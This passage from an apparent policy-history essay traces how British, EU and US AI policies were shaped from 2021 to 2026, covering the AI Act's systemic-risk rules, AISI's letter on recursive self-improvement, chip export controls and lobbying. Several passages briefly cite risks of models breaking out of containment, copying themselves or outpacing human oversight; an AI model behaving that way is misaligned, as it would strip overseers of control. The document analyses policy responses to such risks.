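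Campaigners thought the leaders hadn't gone far enough. Writing for the Future of Life Institute, a think tank that campaigns on extreme risks, Brakel (2026) welcomed the proposed institution as a first step in *We must pressure AI companies*. He wanted governments to press companies to limit recursive self-improvement (AI systems building more capable successors with little or no human involvement) until researchers had made it safe. He also claimed that heads of state had recognised for the first time that companies can't manage the risks alone. Applied to governments, that claim overstates how new the recognition was, since Sunak had argued in 2023 that companies shouldn't be the only ones testing their models.

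The Commission's language changed in the same way. Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) reports two October speeches by Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner responsible for technology. Virkkunen said the AI Office had asked providers of the most advanced models about their security, including whether they ran models in environments the models could not break out of. It had also asked about external evaluation and how companies monitor the use of their models. A regulator worried only about terrorists or false information would have little reason to ask whether models could break out. Virkkunen was also explaining how officials were using a law, which makes her words somewhat better evidence than von der Leyen's 2023 quotation. But she was speaking after well-publicised break-ins, when it would have been awkward to ignore the subject.

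### The AISI letter and the Manchester Compact

British ministers never stopped mentioning loss of control, but for most of the three years after Bletchley they treated it as one risk among several. In a statement to Parliament in February 2025, just after the AI Security Institute was renamed, Kyle wrote that risks might come "from the models themselves" as well as from malicious actors (Parallel Parliament, 2025). The institute likewise listed "risks from autonomous systems" as only one of its subjects. In the UK government's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, which announced the institute's first report on trends in frontier AI, ministers spoke of the need to "unlock the full potential of AI while keeping people safe".

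Governments also varied their emphasis by audience. In the UK government's *AI cyber threats open letter to business leaders*, ministers advised companies to update old software, strengthen passwords and keep backups. This was sensible advice for business leaders, who can do nothing to stop a model escaping its developer's control. The letter doesn't mention loss of control, but given its audience, that is very little evidence of whether ministers feared it.

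Burnham, who became prime minister in July 2026, was cautious at first. MPs asked him about AI in September, after Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, said there was a more than 10% chance that AI could pose a species-ending risk within ten years. Burnham acknowledged "risks to national security", according to AJ Bell's *UK PM acknowledges AI "risks" as Anthropic expert warns of catastrophe*.

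He became much more direct after AISI's directors, Henry de Zoete and Nate Burnikell, wrote to him on 29 November. The government published their letter the next day, at his request. The directors warned that companies increasingly use AI to build their next models, and that recursive self-improvement "has come a lot closer in recent months". They believed that on the current course AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, but said they "remain highly uncertain". The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* quotes their view that current safety techniques have "significant limitations", and that there is no reliable evidence they will be adequate for substantially more capable systems.

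Inc. Russia, a business magazine, gives the fullest account of the evidence. The directors drew on three years of the institute's research and on data from OpenAI, Anthropic and independent organisations. In August 2026, Claude models did the main part of 26% of Anthropic's research work under human supervision, up from less than 1% in February. Each day, the average OpenAI researcher directed AI agents through the equivalent of nearly six eight-hour working days, up from about half a day at the start of the year. The directors did not claim that any company had fully automated developing a new model.

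Their argument applies even without full automation. If AI systems write more code and run more experiments than people can check, companies will have to hand some of the checking to other AI systems. A missed mistake could then affect the next generation of models, which might do more of the checking. Companies also use their strongest models internally for months before release, and may never release some, so governments and outside researchers could learn about a dangerous ability late. The directors added that nobody knows how to guarantee that a model will always act as its developers intend, according to Head Topics' *KI-Watchdog warnt vor selbstentwickelnden Nachfolgern*, a German news summary.

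They also gave reasons for doubt. Shortages of computing power and new training data could slow progress, as could the models' difficulty in interpreting ambiguous results. Many of the figures rest on the assessments of developers, who may benefit from appearing to be ahead. A safety institute may also benefit from alarm, but the government had already announced the institute's extra £120 million in October, and an organisation simply promoting itself would hardly stress how little the available safety techniques can guarantee. The letter is fairly good evidence that the institute's leaders were worried about loss of control in late 2026, but it can't show why ministers founded the institute in 2023.

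Burnham used the letter in evidence to a parliamentary committee on 30 November. He described the world as approaching a dangerous tipping point, though he said he didn't want to be alarmist, as Sunak had in 2023. According to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he wants the G20, a group of the world's largest economies, to agree a "Manchester Compact" on AI during Britain's presidency in 2027. He proposed four principles for it:

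- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and report incidents quickly.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- AI serves the public good and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The first three overlap heavily with the September statement that Britain had not signed at its launch, so the missing signature is poor evidence that the government disagreed with the contents. Burnham also announced a Cabinet committee on AI, which he will chair, and offered AISI's expertise to other countries. He asked companies to be transparent and to work with the institute, which planned to publish proposed international standards before the next G20 meeting, in Miami. According to Inc. Russia, the institute was also drafting voluntary industry standards on monitoring frontier models, openness about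 automated research, and risk management.

Burnham spoke about cyberattacks as well as machines escaping control. He told the committee that AI tools had helped someone attack the Department for Work and Pensions the week before, and that there had been more AI-assisted cyberattacks in November than in the previous six months combined. Attacks on his own departments would give a prime minister a reason to sound serious about AI even if he doubted the longer-term danger. But he could have argued for better defences without warning that AI might soon improve itself with no human direction, and he put that warning first.

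The compact would need the support of governments that explain their AI policies very differently. WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* contrasts Burnham's position with that of Trump, who has made winning the AI race against China a national priority. In September Trump posted that the only guardrail AI needs is a strong and smart president, and that the United States already has one.

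## Who shaped the policies

The European Commission's April 2021 proposal for the AI Act included no special duties for the makers of the most capable models. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) reports that the proposal asked companies that supplied pre-trained models only to cooperate with the businesses building products on them. The rules on systemic risk were therefore added during the negotiations, and leaked drafts show roughly when. For the American and British policies, the evidence consists mostly of records of grants, job changes and meetings. These are good evidence of who had a chance to persuade ministers and officials, but they reveal little about what persuaded them.

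### Parliament's amendments and the opposition to them

For the first two years, negotiators of the EU AI Act argued about uses of AI more than about models. Slovenia, which chaired the member states' talks in late 2021, left general-purpose AI out of its draft. France, which chaired them next, extended some of the high-risk duties to it. The member states settled their position in December 2022, days after the launch of ChatGPT. Kutterer points out that a provider could have avoided the duties in their version by forbidding high-risk uses in its terms.

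The European Parliament moved more slowly, so it had time to react to ChatGPT. It adopted its amendments on 14 June 2023 by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act*. The amendments included Article 28b, which Sidley's *European Parliament Adopts AI Act Compromise Text Covering Foundation and Generative AI* (2023) describes as a dedicated set of duties for providers of "foundation models", roughly what the Act now calls general-purpose models. Providers would have had to involve independent experts and reduce foreseeable dangers to health, safety, basic rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law.

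All the duties in that list can be justified without a fear of catastrophe, and a large majority voted for them, so some rules for models would probably exist without that fear. But Parliament applied these duties to every foundation model and had no separate category for the most capable.

Researchers concerned with extreme risks did much to promote singling out models by their training compute. Kutterer cites a prominent paper of July 2023 that suggested 10^26 operations as a sign that a model might have dangerous capabilities. Its co-authors included staff of the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), two British organisations that work on such risks, and employees of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. In Brussels, negotiators considered thresholds from 10^21 to 10^26. RCG, a group that studies global catastrophic risks, proposed 10^24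 in its *Position Paper AI Act Trilogue* and counted only seven models above that threshold.

Google (2023) lobbied against the whole approach that October. It argued that neither size nor popularity predicts how risky a model is, that compute thresholds would create loopholes, and that the Act should regulate general-purpose AI only in high-risk uses. Three months earlier, staff at its DeepMind division had co-authored the paper proposing a compute threshold.

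The most serious opposition came from France, Germany and Italy. In November 2023 they called for "mandatory self-regulation" of foundation models through codes of conduct, with no penalties at first, according to Euractiv's *France, Germany, Italy push for ‘mandatory self-regulation’ for foundation models* (2023). Under their proposal, Agence Europe adds, companies would have published technical data sheets with their models' intended uses and the results of bias studies. Two developers, France's Mistral and Germany's Aleph Alpha, had pressed for looser rules. Mistral's advisers included Cédric O, a former French minister for digital affairs. On 28 November AI experts warned the German government that dropping foundation models from the Act would be a "historic failure".

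The European governments with the strongest national AI developers tried to remove the model rules because they thought the rules would hurt those developers. This counts against the theory that Europe wrote the rules to hurt American companies.

### Eight days in the final negotiation

Spain chaired the member states' talks in late 2023. Its 28 November draft appears in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023). Comparing that draft with a leaked 6 December text, *Compromise proposal on general purpose AI models/general purpose AI systems* (2023), shows how much changed just before the political agreement of 8 December.

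| | 28 November | 6 December |
|---|---|---|
| Compute threshold | 10^26 operations | 10^25 operations |
| Threshold for number of users | 10,000 business users in the EU | None in the main article |
| Examples of systemic risk | National security, public policy, public health | CBRN weapons, cyberattacks, loss of control, models copying themselves, bias, disinformation |
| Adversarial testing | Describe it in the documentation, where applicable | A duty for models with systemic risk |
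| Risks the provider must address | Those from release or use | Those from development as well |

Outside researchers estimated that GPT-4, then the leading model, had taken about 2 × 10^25 operations to train. The lower compute threshold from December covered it, whereas the November threshold might have covered no model on the market. By April 2026 the December threshold looked too low, as Bertuzzi (2026), in *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test*, expected tens of models to pass it within months.

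The list of dangers added to the AI Act in December is the Act's most explicit language on catastrophic risk, and it came mostly from two diplomatic agreements that were then about five weeks old. Its drafters took much of the wording almost unchanged from a code of conduct for AI developers, which the G7 had agreed in October and Japan's Ministry of Foreign Affairs published. The dangers in that code include models "making copies of themselves" and a chain reaction affecting an entire city. The drafters also added the Bletchley Declaration's phrase about control.

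But the special category for systemic risk, with most of its final duties, already existed on 28 November. Spain justified it by saying that a highly capable model's outputs might not be "known and understood" when the company developed and released it, a concern that applies to unpredictable products in general. Others wanted a second tier because of how widely companies used certain models. Stanford CRFM (2023), a university research centre on foundation models, proposed stricter rules once a model had a significant impact on society.

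The EU also had a precedent in the Digital Services Act, a 2022 law that requires the largest online platforms to assess "systemic risks". Kutterer thinks this precedent, the argument over existential risk and the rush to finish the AI Act all probably shaped the outcome. If so, Europe might well have created a special category even if no one had feared catastrophe, but it would have been much less likely to choose compute as the main trigger or to list self-copying models as a concern. The drafts don't show who asked for each change, so this remains uncertain.

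### How the Code's list of risks got shorter

The *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), published in March, narrowed the risks that companies must always assess by moving violations of fundamental rights to a second list of risks for companies to consider. Early drafts had put these violations on the main list, alongside dangers such as CBRN weapons and loss of control, according to the Australian law firm Gilbert + Tobin. The drafters reasoned that a developer can't know all the ways others will use its model, so the businesses building products on it should take responsibility for rights.

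That argument is fair for a recruitment tool whose maker chooses how to rank applicants, but it is less convincing for bias in the model itself, because the developer can test for that just as it tests for knowledge of pathogens.

Civil society groups warned in the 5Rights Foundation's *Joint letter on behalf of Civil Society participants* (2025) that a provider could decide not to assess an optional risk and then withhold information about it from other businesses. They also thought the Code would be a poor basis for later technical standards if it treated rights only as background information. Members of the European Parliament complained to the Commission that the drafts were "completely reinterpreting and narrowing a legal text", according to ANSA (2025). Fortune (2025) reports that some of the Act's negotiators blamed lobbying by American technology companies and pressure from the Trump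 administration.

The companies had asked for less demanding rules in the Code. In a confidential paper quoted in Corporate Europe Observatory's *Coded for Privileged Access*, Meta called the Code's second draft "regulatory overreach". The *Summary of the AI Act Code of Practice*, a lobbying paper in the German parliament's register, warned that the rules could be overly prescriptive, unnecessary and even dangerous. Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate influence, thought the companies already had too much say. It and another campaign group, LobbyControl, found that technology companies had "structural advantages" in the drafting (Kroet, 2025, *Big Tech watered down AI Code of Practice*).

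These complaints make the final list hard to interpret, because two groups could have supported the change for different reasons. People who feared catastrophe most would have wanted to concentrate on weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control. Companies that wanted less work would have welcomed the removal of the duty on rights, especially if they already tested their models for weapons and hacking risks under their own safety policies.

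Loss of control stayed on the compulsory list, which is more revealing. If the companies had simply dictated the text, it would have been an obvious risk to remove, because it is speculative and hard to measure. Some drafters cared about it a great deal, including Yoshua Bengio, who had been warning about it since 2023 and had also joined the British taskforce that became AISI as an adviser.

### Where the chip controls came from

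The idea of controlling chips grew out of competition with China. In 2018 Congress created the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence, chaired by Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google. Its final report, in March 2021, recommended keeping the United States at least two generations ahead of China in advanced chips. Sullivan dismissed that sort of limited lead as inadequate the following year. The report also recommended that Washington work with the Netherlands and Japan, whose companies make essential chipmaking machines, to keep those machines from China.

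Analysts at CSET, the Georgetown research centre, worked out how such a policy could succeed. Saif Khan explained in papers from 2019 onwards that a few companies in the United States, the Netherlands and Japan controlled the most difficult steps in chipmaking, the "choke points". If the three governments withheld their chipmaking machines, China could not easily build its own advanced factories and would depend on imported chips, which the governments could also restrict. Khan presented this mainly as a way for democracies to keep an advantage in technology that mattered for security. He later worked on technology policy at the White House and the Commerce Department. Tarun Chhabra, another CSET researcher, led the National Security Council's technology team when BIS issued the first chip rule.

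Jason Matheny is the most direct link between this work and fear of catastrophe. In 2007 he published a paper called *Reducing the Risk of Human Extinction*. He later served on Schmidt's commission, was CSET's founding director and then oversaw technology and national security policy in Biden's White House. An October 2023 Politico investigation, *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*, calls him a luminary of effective altruism, a movement that tries to use evidence to find the most effective ways to do good. Many of its members prioritize preventing human extinction. Open Philanthropy, a funder close to the movement, gave CSET $55 million before its launch in 2019 and another $42 million in 2021.

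At least one senior official who cared about extinction was in a position to influence the chip policy, and his old research centre, CSET, had supplied some of the arguments for it. That doesn't mean extinction was the reason for the policy. In 2019, when CSET was new, the first Trump administration was already restricting sales to the Chinese company Huawei and pressing the Dutch government to stop the most advanced chipmaking machine from reaching China. In 2020 it extended US law to chips made abroad for Huawei with American technology. Trade officials and people worried about China's army already had the policy's aim and most of its legal tools before CSET's researchers entered the White House.

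The researchers may have influenced the design of the US export controls more than the decision to impose them. The October 2022 rule targets data-centre chips and defines them by their speed and connections. That approach suits people who think large AI models will be especially powerful, but it also suits people worried about military supercomputers. No documents comparable to the leaked European drafts are public for this rule, so it's difficult to say who proposed which threshold.

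### The taskforce that became AISI

British policy changed direction within a few months. A government white paper in March 2023 mentioned existential risk only in passing, as a high-impact but low-probability risk. In April Ian Hogarth, a technology investor, wrote in the Financial Times that a race to "God-like AI" could lead to the destruction of the human race. In May Prime Minister Rishi Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic at Downing Street (Perrigo 2025, *Ground zero for AI safety*). The official statement after the meeting listed existential threats among the subjects discussed. In June the government put Hogarth in charge of its new AI taskforce.

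Ministers originally meant the taskforce to build up Britain's own AI capability. Under Hogarth it concentrated on safety, and he told the Financial Times that he was particularly concerned about engineered viruses and AI-powered cyberattacks. The taskforce became the Frontier AI Taskforce in September and the AI Safety Institute in November. This sequence is some of the best evidence that fear of catastrophe changed a policy, because Britain would otherwise probably have spent the £100 million on the original plan.

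Several people around the taskforce had links to effective altruism. The movement's donors had funded three of the first four organisations the taskforce announced as partners that September. One was the Center for AI Safety, which had received $5.2 million from Open Philanthropy and had organised the warning about extinction that Sunak later quoted. CLTR presented the July paper on frontier models at Downing Street, to an audience that included Sunak's AI advisers. Matt Clifford, who helped prepare the Bletchley summit for Sunak, told an effective altruism conference in June that people concerned about AI safety should consider joining the government. A government spokesperson said Clifford was not part of the movement's core.

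AI companies also had links to the policymakers. Hogarth had invested in Anthropic, and the heads of three leading developers had Sunak's attention before he announced the summit. ITPro Today's *World Leaders Are Gathering at the U.K.’s AI Summit* (2023) cites observers with a more ordinary explanation, that the UK wanted international influence and economic benefits. Those motives explain why the UK would host a summit, but not why the agenda focused on catastrophic dangers over those already affecting people at work. Critics asked for an explanation of that choice at the time, and PoliticsHome's *Key Players Remain Unconvinced About The Government’s AI Safety Summit* records doubts among technology and political figures about the summit's focus.

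### The claim that effective altruists steered policy

The claim that donors shaped AI policy is most persuasive when it rests on who was available to advise governments. Before ChatGPT, few people outside the companies knew much about advanced AI, and donors worried about human extinction funded many of those who did. When governments suddenly needed advice, they turned to these experts. The donors could therefore shape policy without plotting in secret or telling anyone what to write.

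A good deal of documentary evidence from Washington supports this. Politico found that Open Philanthropy had set aside nearly $3 million in 2022 for what became the first group of fellows at the Horizon Institute for Public Service, a non-profit that places technology experts in government. Fellows worked for three senators leading on AI legislation and at the Defense, Homeland Security and State departments. In an August 2022 document, Open Philanthropy invited candidates "who share Open Philanthropy's interests in global catastrophic risks", though it added that it valued ideological diversity. In spring 2023 Open Philanthropy gave $15.5 million to RAND, a think tank that Matheny by then ran, for work on advanced AI and biosecurity.

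Critics also see a conflict of interest. Open Philanthropy gave OpenAI $30 million in 2017. Its main donor, Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz, invested in Anthropic, and one of its programme officers sat on Anthropic's board. Deborah Raji, an AI researcher at Berkeley, told Politico that licensing advanced AI would entrench the leading companies, because only a few could meet the requirements. *Engaging with Long-term AI Risk Narratives* (2025), by the European campaign group AlgorithmWatch, argues that the movement receives "outsized resources" because its ideas suit Silicon Valley.

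David Sacks, Trump's adviser on AI, accused the same funder of nearly the opposite. According to Fortune (2025), he said its "propaganda money" had turned Americans against AI and the industry. As evidence he cited polls in which 83% of Chinese respondents, but only 39% of Americans, thought AI's benefits outweighed its harms. The two countries differ in many other ways, including how freely people can criticise a government priority, so the polls are poor evidence of what the money did.

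The organisations deny that donors control them. CSET told Politico that it chose its own research and recommendations, and RAND said its rules prevent funders from influencing its conclusions. Horizon said it didn't screen applicants for belief in long-term risks. Its fellows were junior staff working for people with their own aims. The House Science Committee said its fellow worked on the committee's priorities, which included American competitiveness. Haydn Belfield, a Cambridge researcher who identifies with the movement, said existential-risk groups had lobbied the British government for years but had not become better at it. He thought events had made ministers more receptive.

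Some of the larger claims can't be right, because the RAND grants came after the first chip rule and Horizon's fellowship was only getting started when BIS issued it. Support for the chip controls also extended well beyond the movement. The Washington Examiner's *Effective Altruism-linked nonprofit placed fellows in key government offices, secured influence* is critical of Horizon but notes that national security hawks wanted export controls too. A grant or a job can show that someone who feared catastrophe was involved in a decision, but it can't show whose reason prevailed when everyone else involved wanted the same measure for another reason.

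The companies also disagreed with one another. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, urged Congress to license developers of advanced AI, while Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark opposed licensing because it "looks like picking winners". Open Philanthropy argued that rules for frontier models would burden rich companies but not small ones. Its critics replied that new rivals, unlike rich companies, could not afford to comply. Either effect is possible, depending on where a law sets its threshold. But Google, Meta and Mistral all lobbied against parts of the European rules, which is evidence against the idea that the industry wanted them as a barrier to competitors.

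The influence claim fits the 2023 reporting duty for American developers better than it fits the chip controls. The Daily Beast's *The AI Doomers Have Infiltrated Washington*, a polemic against the movement, asserts that RAND heavily shaped the executive order containing the duty. The timing is consistent with this, and the order addresses biological data and models that evade human control, which are both interests of RAND's funder. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office. He kept the chip controls, which the hawks also wanted, but later relaxed them.

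## What governments kept and gave up when safety was costly

Since January 2025, all three governments have had to choose between AI safety measures and other things they wanted, such as export sales, a trade deal or faster growth. These choices are better evidence of priorities than speeches, because they require a government to give up one thing to keep another. They can still be misread, because a government that kept a measure may have given up little to do so, and officials who dropped one may have thought it useless.

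### The reporting duty and the Diffusion Rule

On his first day back in office, Trump revoked Biden's 2023 executive order, ending the only federal requirement that American developers report their training plans and safety tests. The White House said the order had burdened companies and held back innovation. Three days later Trump signed a replacement, which made it policy to "sustain and enhance America's global AI dominance" and did not require developers to report anything.

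Keeping the duty would have required little extra work, since the leading developers already ran such tests and only had to send in the results. Dropping such a light requirement suggests that the new administration was not very worried about catastrophe. But Republicans had promised in their 2024 platform to repeal the whole order, which also dealt with discrimination and workers' rights, and had complained of its "Radical Leftwing ideas". Trump may have been getting rid of his predecessor's order without giving runaway AI much thought. His administration also kept a small federal testing body, the US AI Safety Institute, which it renamed the Center for AI Standards and Innovation in June 2025 and told to concentrate on "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological and chemical weapons.

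Keeping the Diffusion Rule would have cost far more. FedScoop's *Biden administration unveils export controls on AI models, chips* reports that in January 2025 a trade group for software and AI companies asked the incoming administration to withdraw the rule, warning that it would discourage other countries from using American technology. Nvidia's head of government affairs said the rule "would do nothing to enhance U.S. security" and would even cover technology found in gaming computers.

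Two days before companies had to comply, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. Trump was beginning a tour of Gulf states, where American companies were about to announce large chip sales. BIS said the rule would have hurt innovation and relations with the countries it put in a second tier. The second reason is fair even to someone who fears catastrophe, because a worldwide control works badly if friendly governments resent it.

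The delay that followed is harder to defend, because BIS took eighteen months to deliver the replacement it had promised. The National Law Review compares this to throwing out a working toaster before buying a new one. The withdrawal also left companies unsure whether part of the older rules still applied. According to Crowell & Moring's *BIS confirms advanced chip license requirements* (2026), BIS waited until 31 May 2026 to confirm that sellers still needed a licence to supply the foreign subsidiaries of Chinese companies. If the administration had seen the danger as urgent and the Diffusion Rule as a clumsy answer to it, it would probably have hurried to write a better rule.

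### Selling permission to sell

In April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it needed a licence to sell China the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to stay within the 2023 limits. The government said it was worried that the chips might end up in a Chinese supercomputer. In July the administration said it would grant the licences. In August Nvidia and its competitor AMD agreed to give the government 15% of their revenue from chip sales to China as part of a deal to get licences, according to the Associated Press' *Sales of a powerful Nvidia AI chip to China gets the greenlight* (2026).

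The H20 chip had not changed between April and August, but the circumstances of the trade war had. China had restricted exports of the rare-earth magnets that American factories need, and Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said the H20 was part of the deal to restore the supply. Trump called the chip obsolete. Lutnick also argued that Washington should sell China enough for its developers to "get addicted to the American technology stack" (quoted in Croucher, 2026, *Why Nvidia is a war over "America First"*).

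The administration used at least one other export control in the same way. To close a loophole, BIS had issued a rule extending export restrictions to any company at least half owned by blacklisted ones. Only weeks later, after trade talks with China, the administration suspended the rule for a year (Cassidy Levy Kent, *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year*, 2025).

A government can bargain with something it considers important, and officials may have thought they were giving up little because the H20 was a weak chip for training large models. The 15% share is harder to explain as a safety measure, since paying a fee doesn't make a chip any less useful to an army or a careless laboratory. It makes sense if the government wanted money, or wanted to show voters that it had got something in return. The fee was also legally awkward, because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports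 and export law forbids charging for a licence application. It may have raised very little, since Chinese regulators, reportedly insulted by Lutnick's remark, pressed companies to stop ordering the H20.

The December 2025 decision to allow H200 sales was a bigger concession. An H200 is almost seven times as fast as an H20 by the official measure. The 25% charge was imposed as a duty on chips passing through the United States, which avoided the problem of an export tax. Trump defended the sales as good for American jobs, and Nvidia called the policy a "thoughtful balance". A group of Democratic senators objected that the chips could help China's army and manufacturers and make its cyberattacks on the United States more effective.

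*November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites licensing records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by 11 May 2026. If they were all H200s, they would provide more than 1,100 times the computing power that a foreign data centre may now rent to Chinese companies without a licence. The approvals are good evidence of what the administration was willing to allow, but a poor measure of what China gained, because none of the chips had shipped by that date and Beijing restricted purchases that Washington had approved. H200 shipments to China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the last quarter it had reported when Croucher wrote.

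### Two ways to beat China

Croucher describes the administration as split between Lutnick, who wanted to keep China dependent on American chips, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who wanted to cut it off from the best ones. The case for dependence is that when a Chinese laboratory builds on Nvidia's products, an American company gets the money and the laboratory's engineers learn tools that would be hard to abandon. If Nvidia leaves, the money goes to Chinese competitors that may one day sell to everyone else. Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, called the controls "a failure" in 2025 and said they had cut his company's share of the Chinese market from almost 95% to 50%.

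The case for denial holds if the controls delay China and raise its costs, even if they don't stop it permanently. Supporters of denial add that China's dependence on US chips is useful only if Washington can cut off the supply, which it can't do if chips reach China through middlemen. Beijing's own restrictions on purchases also weaken Lutnick's argument, since a customer trying this hard to avoid dependence gives the seller little leverage.

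Both arguments are about how to win. Someone mainly worried about catastrophe would ask whether a Chinese laboratory with more chips would train a model it couldn't control, or whether dependence on US chips could let Washington insist on safety tests. Gaining that leverage could have been a respectable reason to sell. But the conditions BIS attached to the H200 sales cover who gets the chips and how they use them, and don't require buyers to test their models for dangerous abilities.

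### Congress tries to take back the decision

Members of Congress from both parties have tried to limit the administration's freedom to approve sales. Their first serious attempt, the Gain AI Act, would have given American companies priority over Chinese buyers for AI chips. Nvidia led a lobbying campaign against it in 2025 and, with White House support, got it removed from the annual defence bill, according to Eastland's *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*. A month later the administration's own H200 rule required exporters to certify that their sales would not delay American orders. The White House evidently accepted much of the act's aim but didn't want Congress to limit its discretion.

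The next attempt, the AI Overwatch Act, passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee by 42 votes to 2 in January 2026. Kasanmascheff (2026), in *US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China*, says the original version would have required the Commerce Department to notify Congress at least 30 days before approving certain licences, so that Congress could pass a resolution to block them. The later version bans some sales outright. By 4 December 2026, congressional leaders and the relevant committee chairmen had agreed to attach it to the new defence bill along with two other measures:

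- **AI Overwatch Act:** bars sales to China of chips in the class of Nvidia's Blackwell, the generation after the H200, and limits remote access to advanced chips abroad.
- **Chip Security Act:** has the Commerce Department require a way to track exported AI chips, either by location or through inventory checks.
- **Match Act:** tightens controls on chipmaking machines from companies such as ASML, in the Netherlands.

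Congress had not yet passed the defence bill, though it has passed one every year for more than half a century. Lau and colleagues call the Blackwell ban permanent, while Eastland says it lasts at least 18 months.

As Eastland describes it, the ban would not end the H200 sales that prompted much of the argument. It would mainly stop a president from going further, and Trump has said repeatedly that China shouldn't have Blackwells. The chip industry also won a concession in the Match Act. An earlier version would have forbidden companies to service certain machines already in China, but the current version lets them apply for permission.

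The 42–2 vote shows that unrestricted sales have little support in Congress. It is weak evidence that members fear a catastrophe, because keeping chips from China appeals to almost everyone who distrusts China. Rules for American developers have moved more slowly. A Republican and a Democrat wrote the FRONTIER Act, which would set federal safety standards for powerful models, but in November 2026 the Democrat was still revising it. Her new outline added audits and disclosure for recursive self-improvement, and the Republican had not yet agreed to the changes. Congress may simply find it easier to agree on chips, but that would itself reflect how widely members share the rivalry with China.

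### The November rule and Huang's resignation

Lutnick's department held off the Treasury for months. Caputo and Curi (2026), citing six officials and other insiders, report in *Scoop* that Trump approved action against suspected chip diversion in May, in August and on 5 November 2026, and that Lutnick stalled each time. At the November meeting, Lutnick warned that new controls would start a trade war with China, and the others replied that China was already doing what he feared. A department spokeswoman denied that Bessent had confronted Lutnick and didn't immediately comment on the rest.

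Bessent made part of the complaint publicly. According to Catalini and Rugaber, in *NVIDIA SCANDAL SPARKS TRUMP CABINET SPLIT*, he said several departments had wanted for months to blacklist Megaspeed, a Singapore company suspected of passing Nvidia chips to China, but that "Commerce has the pen". Megaspeed denies wrongdoing. Huang resigned on 12 November after admitting to an affair with a former Megaspeed executive whom American intelligence suspected of working for China. Four days later, BIS announced its rule on renting chips.

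The rule runs to 132 pages, so officials had probably started writing it before the scandal became public at the end of October. The resignation more likely broke a deadlock than created the policy. BIS also skipped the usual public comment period before the rule took effect, but export law allows this, so the haste is only weak evidence of alarm.

The alarm was about China. Johnson (2026), in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad*, quotes the rule's aim of making it harder for companies from "countries of concern" to train advanced models. He also sees in the rule a growing concern about hacking and the design of bioweapons, but gives no official source for this. Trump lobbied Nvidia's board to bring Huang back, and it did so on 23 November. A president can want both a working chip company and tighter controls, but for most of the year the department in charge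 of the controls had caused the delay, and Trump didn't overrule it until the scandal made waiting embarrassing.

This is the main difficulty with inferring motives from American decisions. The administration's policy was Lutnick's in October and closer to Bessent's in late November. Apart from concern about bad publicity, there was no sign that the government as a whole had become more or less afraid of anything.

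### A voluntary accord at home

On 29 September 2026, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "White House Accord on Super Intelligence". According to the Associated Press and Forbes, the companies agreed to set up internal controls, hire an external auditor and form a board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but no court can enforce it. He defended the light approach by promising never to "stifle" AI.

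The accord is the first White House measure since the revoked order on how American developers manage their own models, so it's the best evidence that the administration gave some weight to accidents at home. An external auditor could in principle learn more than the government learned from the old reports, which described the companies' own tests. But the administration gave up almost nothing for the accord, and companies can ignore it without breaking the law.

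Seven weeks later the same administration published binding rules for anyone supplying chips to data centres with large Chinese customers. Legal convenience is at most part of the explanation. Export law lets the president act quickly against foreign buyers, but Biden had based the reporting duty for domestic developers on the Defense Production Act, and Trump could have tried the same. Instead he accepted promises from American companies about the dangers of their own models, while using enforceable rules to address the danger from China.

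### What Europe postponed

European companies and the US government both pressed European officials to weaken the AI Act. In July 2025 more than forty European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the Commission for a two-year pause in the rules for general-purpose models and high-risk uses. A Commission spokesman replied that there would be no pause. The US mission to the EU had already objected to the Code of Practice. In August Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital rules he considered unfair to American companies, and in November Lutnick linked lower steel tariffs to changes in those rules. Most of the US pressure concerned digital taxes and platform laws, and only part of it concerned the AI Act.

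The Commission then proposed delaying the rules for high-risk uses, in a package called the Digital Omnibus that became law on 27 July 2026. The table uses the new dates from Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026).

| Part of the Act | Original date | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| Duties for general-purpose models, including those with systemic risk | August 2025 | Unchanged |
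| Fines for providers of those models | August 2026 | Unchanged |
| High-risk uses such as hiring, credit and policing | August 2026 | December 2027 |
| High-risk AI in products such as medical devices, toys and lifts | August 2027 | August 2028 |

The official reasons for the delay are that the technical standards companies needed were late and that member states had been slow to set up the authorities that would enforce the rules. These reasons fit the rules Europe postponed quite well, but they couldn't justify delaying the rules for general-purpose models, whose makers already had a Code of Practice and a supervisor in Brussels.

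Europe therefore delayed rules mostly about ordinary unfairness and product safety, and kept the part of the Act that most directly addresses catastrophic risk. It also strengthened the AI Office, giving it the power to inspect and to impose recurring penalties, and sole oversight of certain products that developers build on their own general-purpose models. The rules on the most capable models would have been an obvious concession to offer Washington, since they fall largely on American companies.

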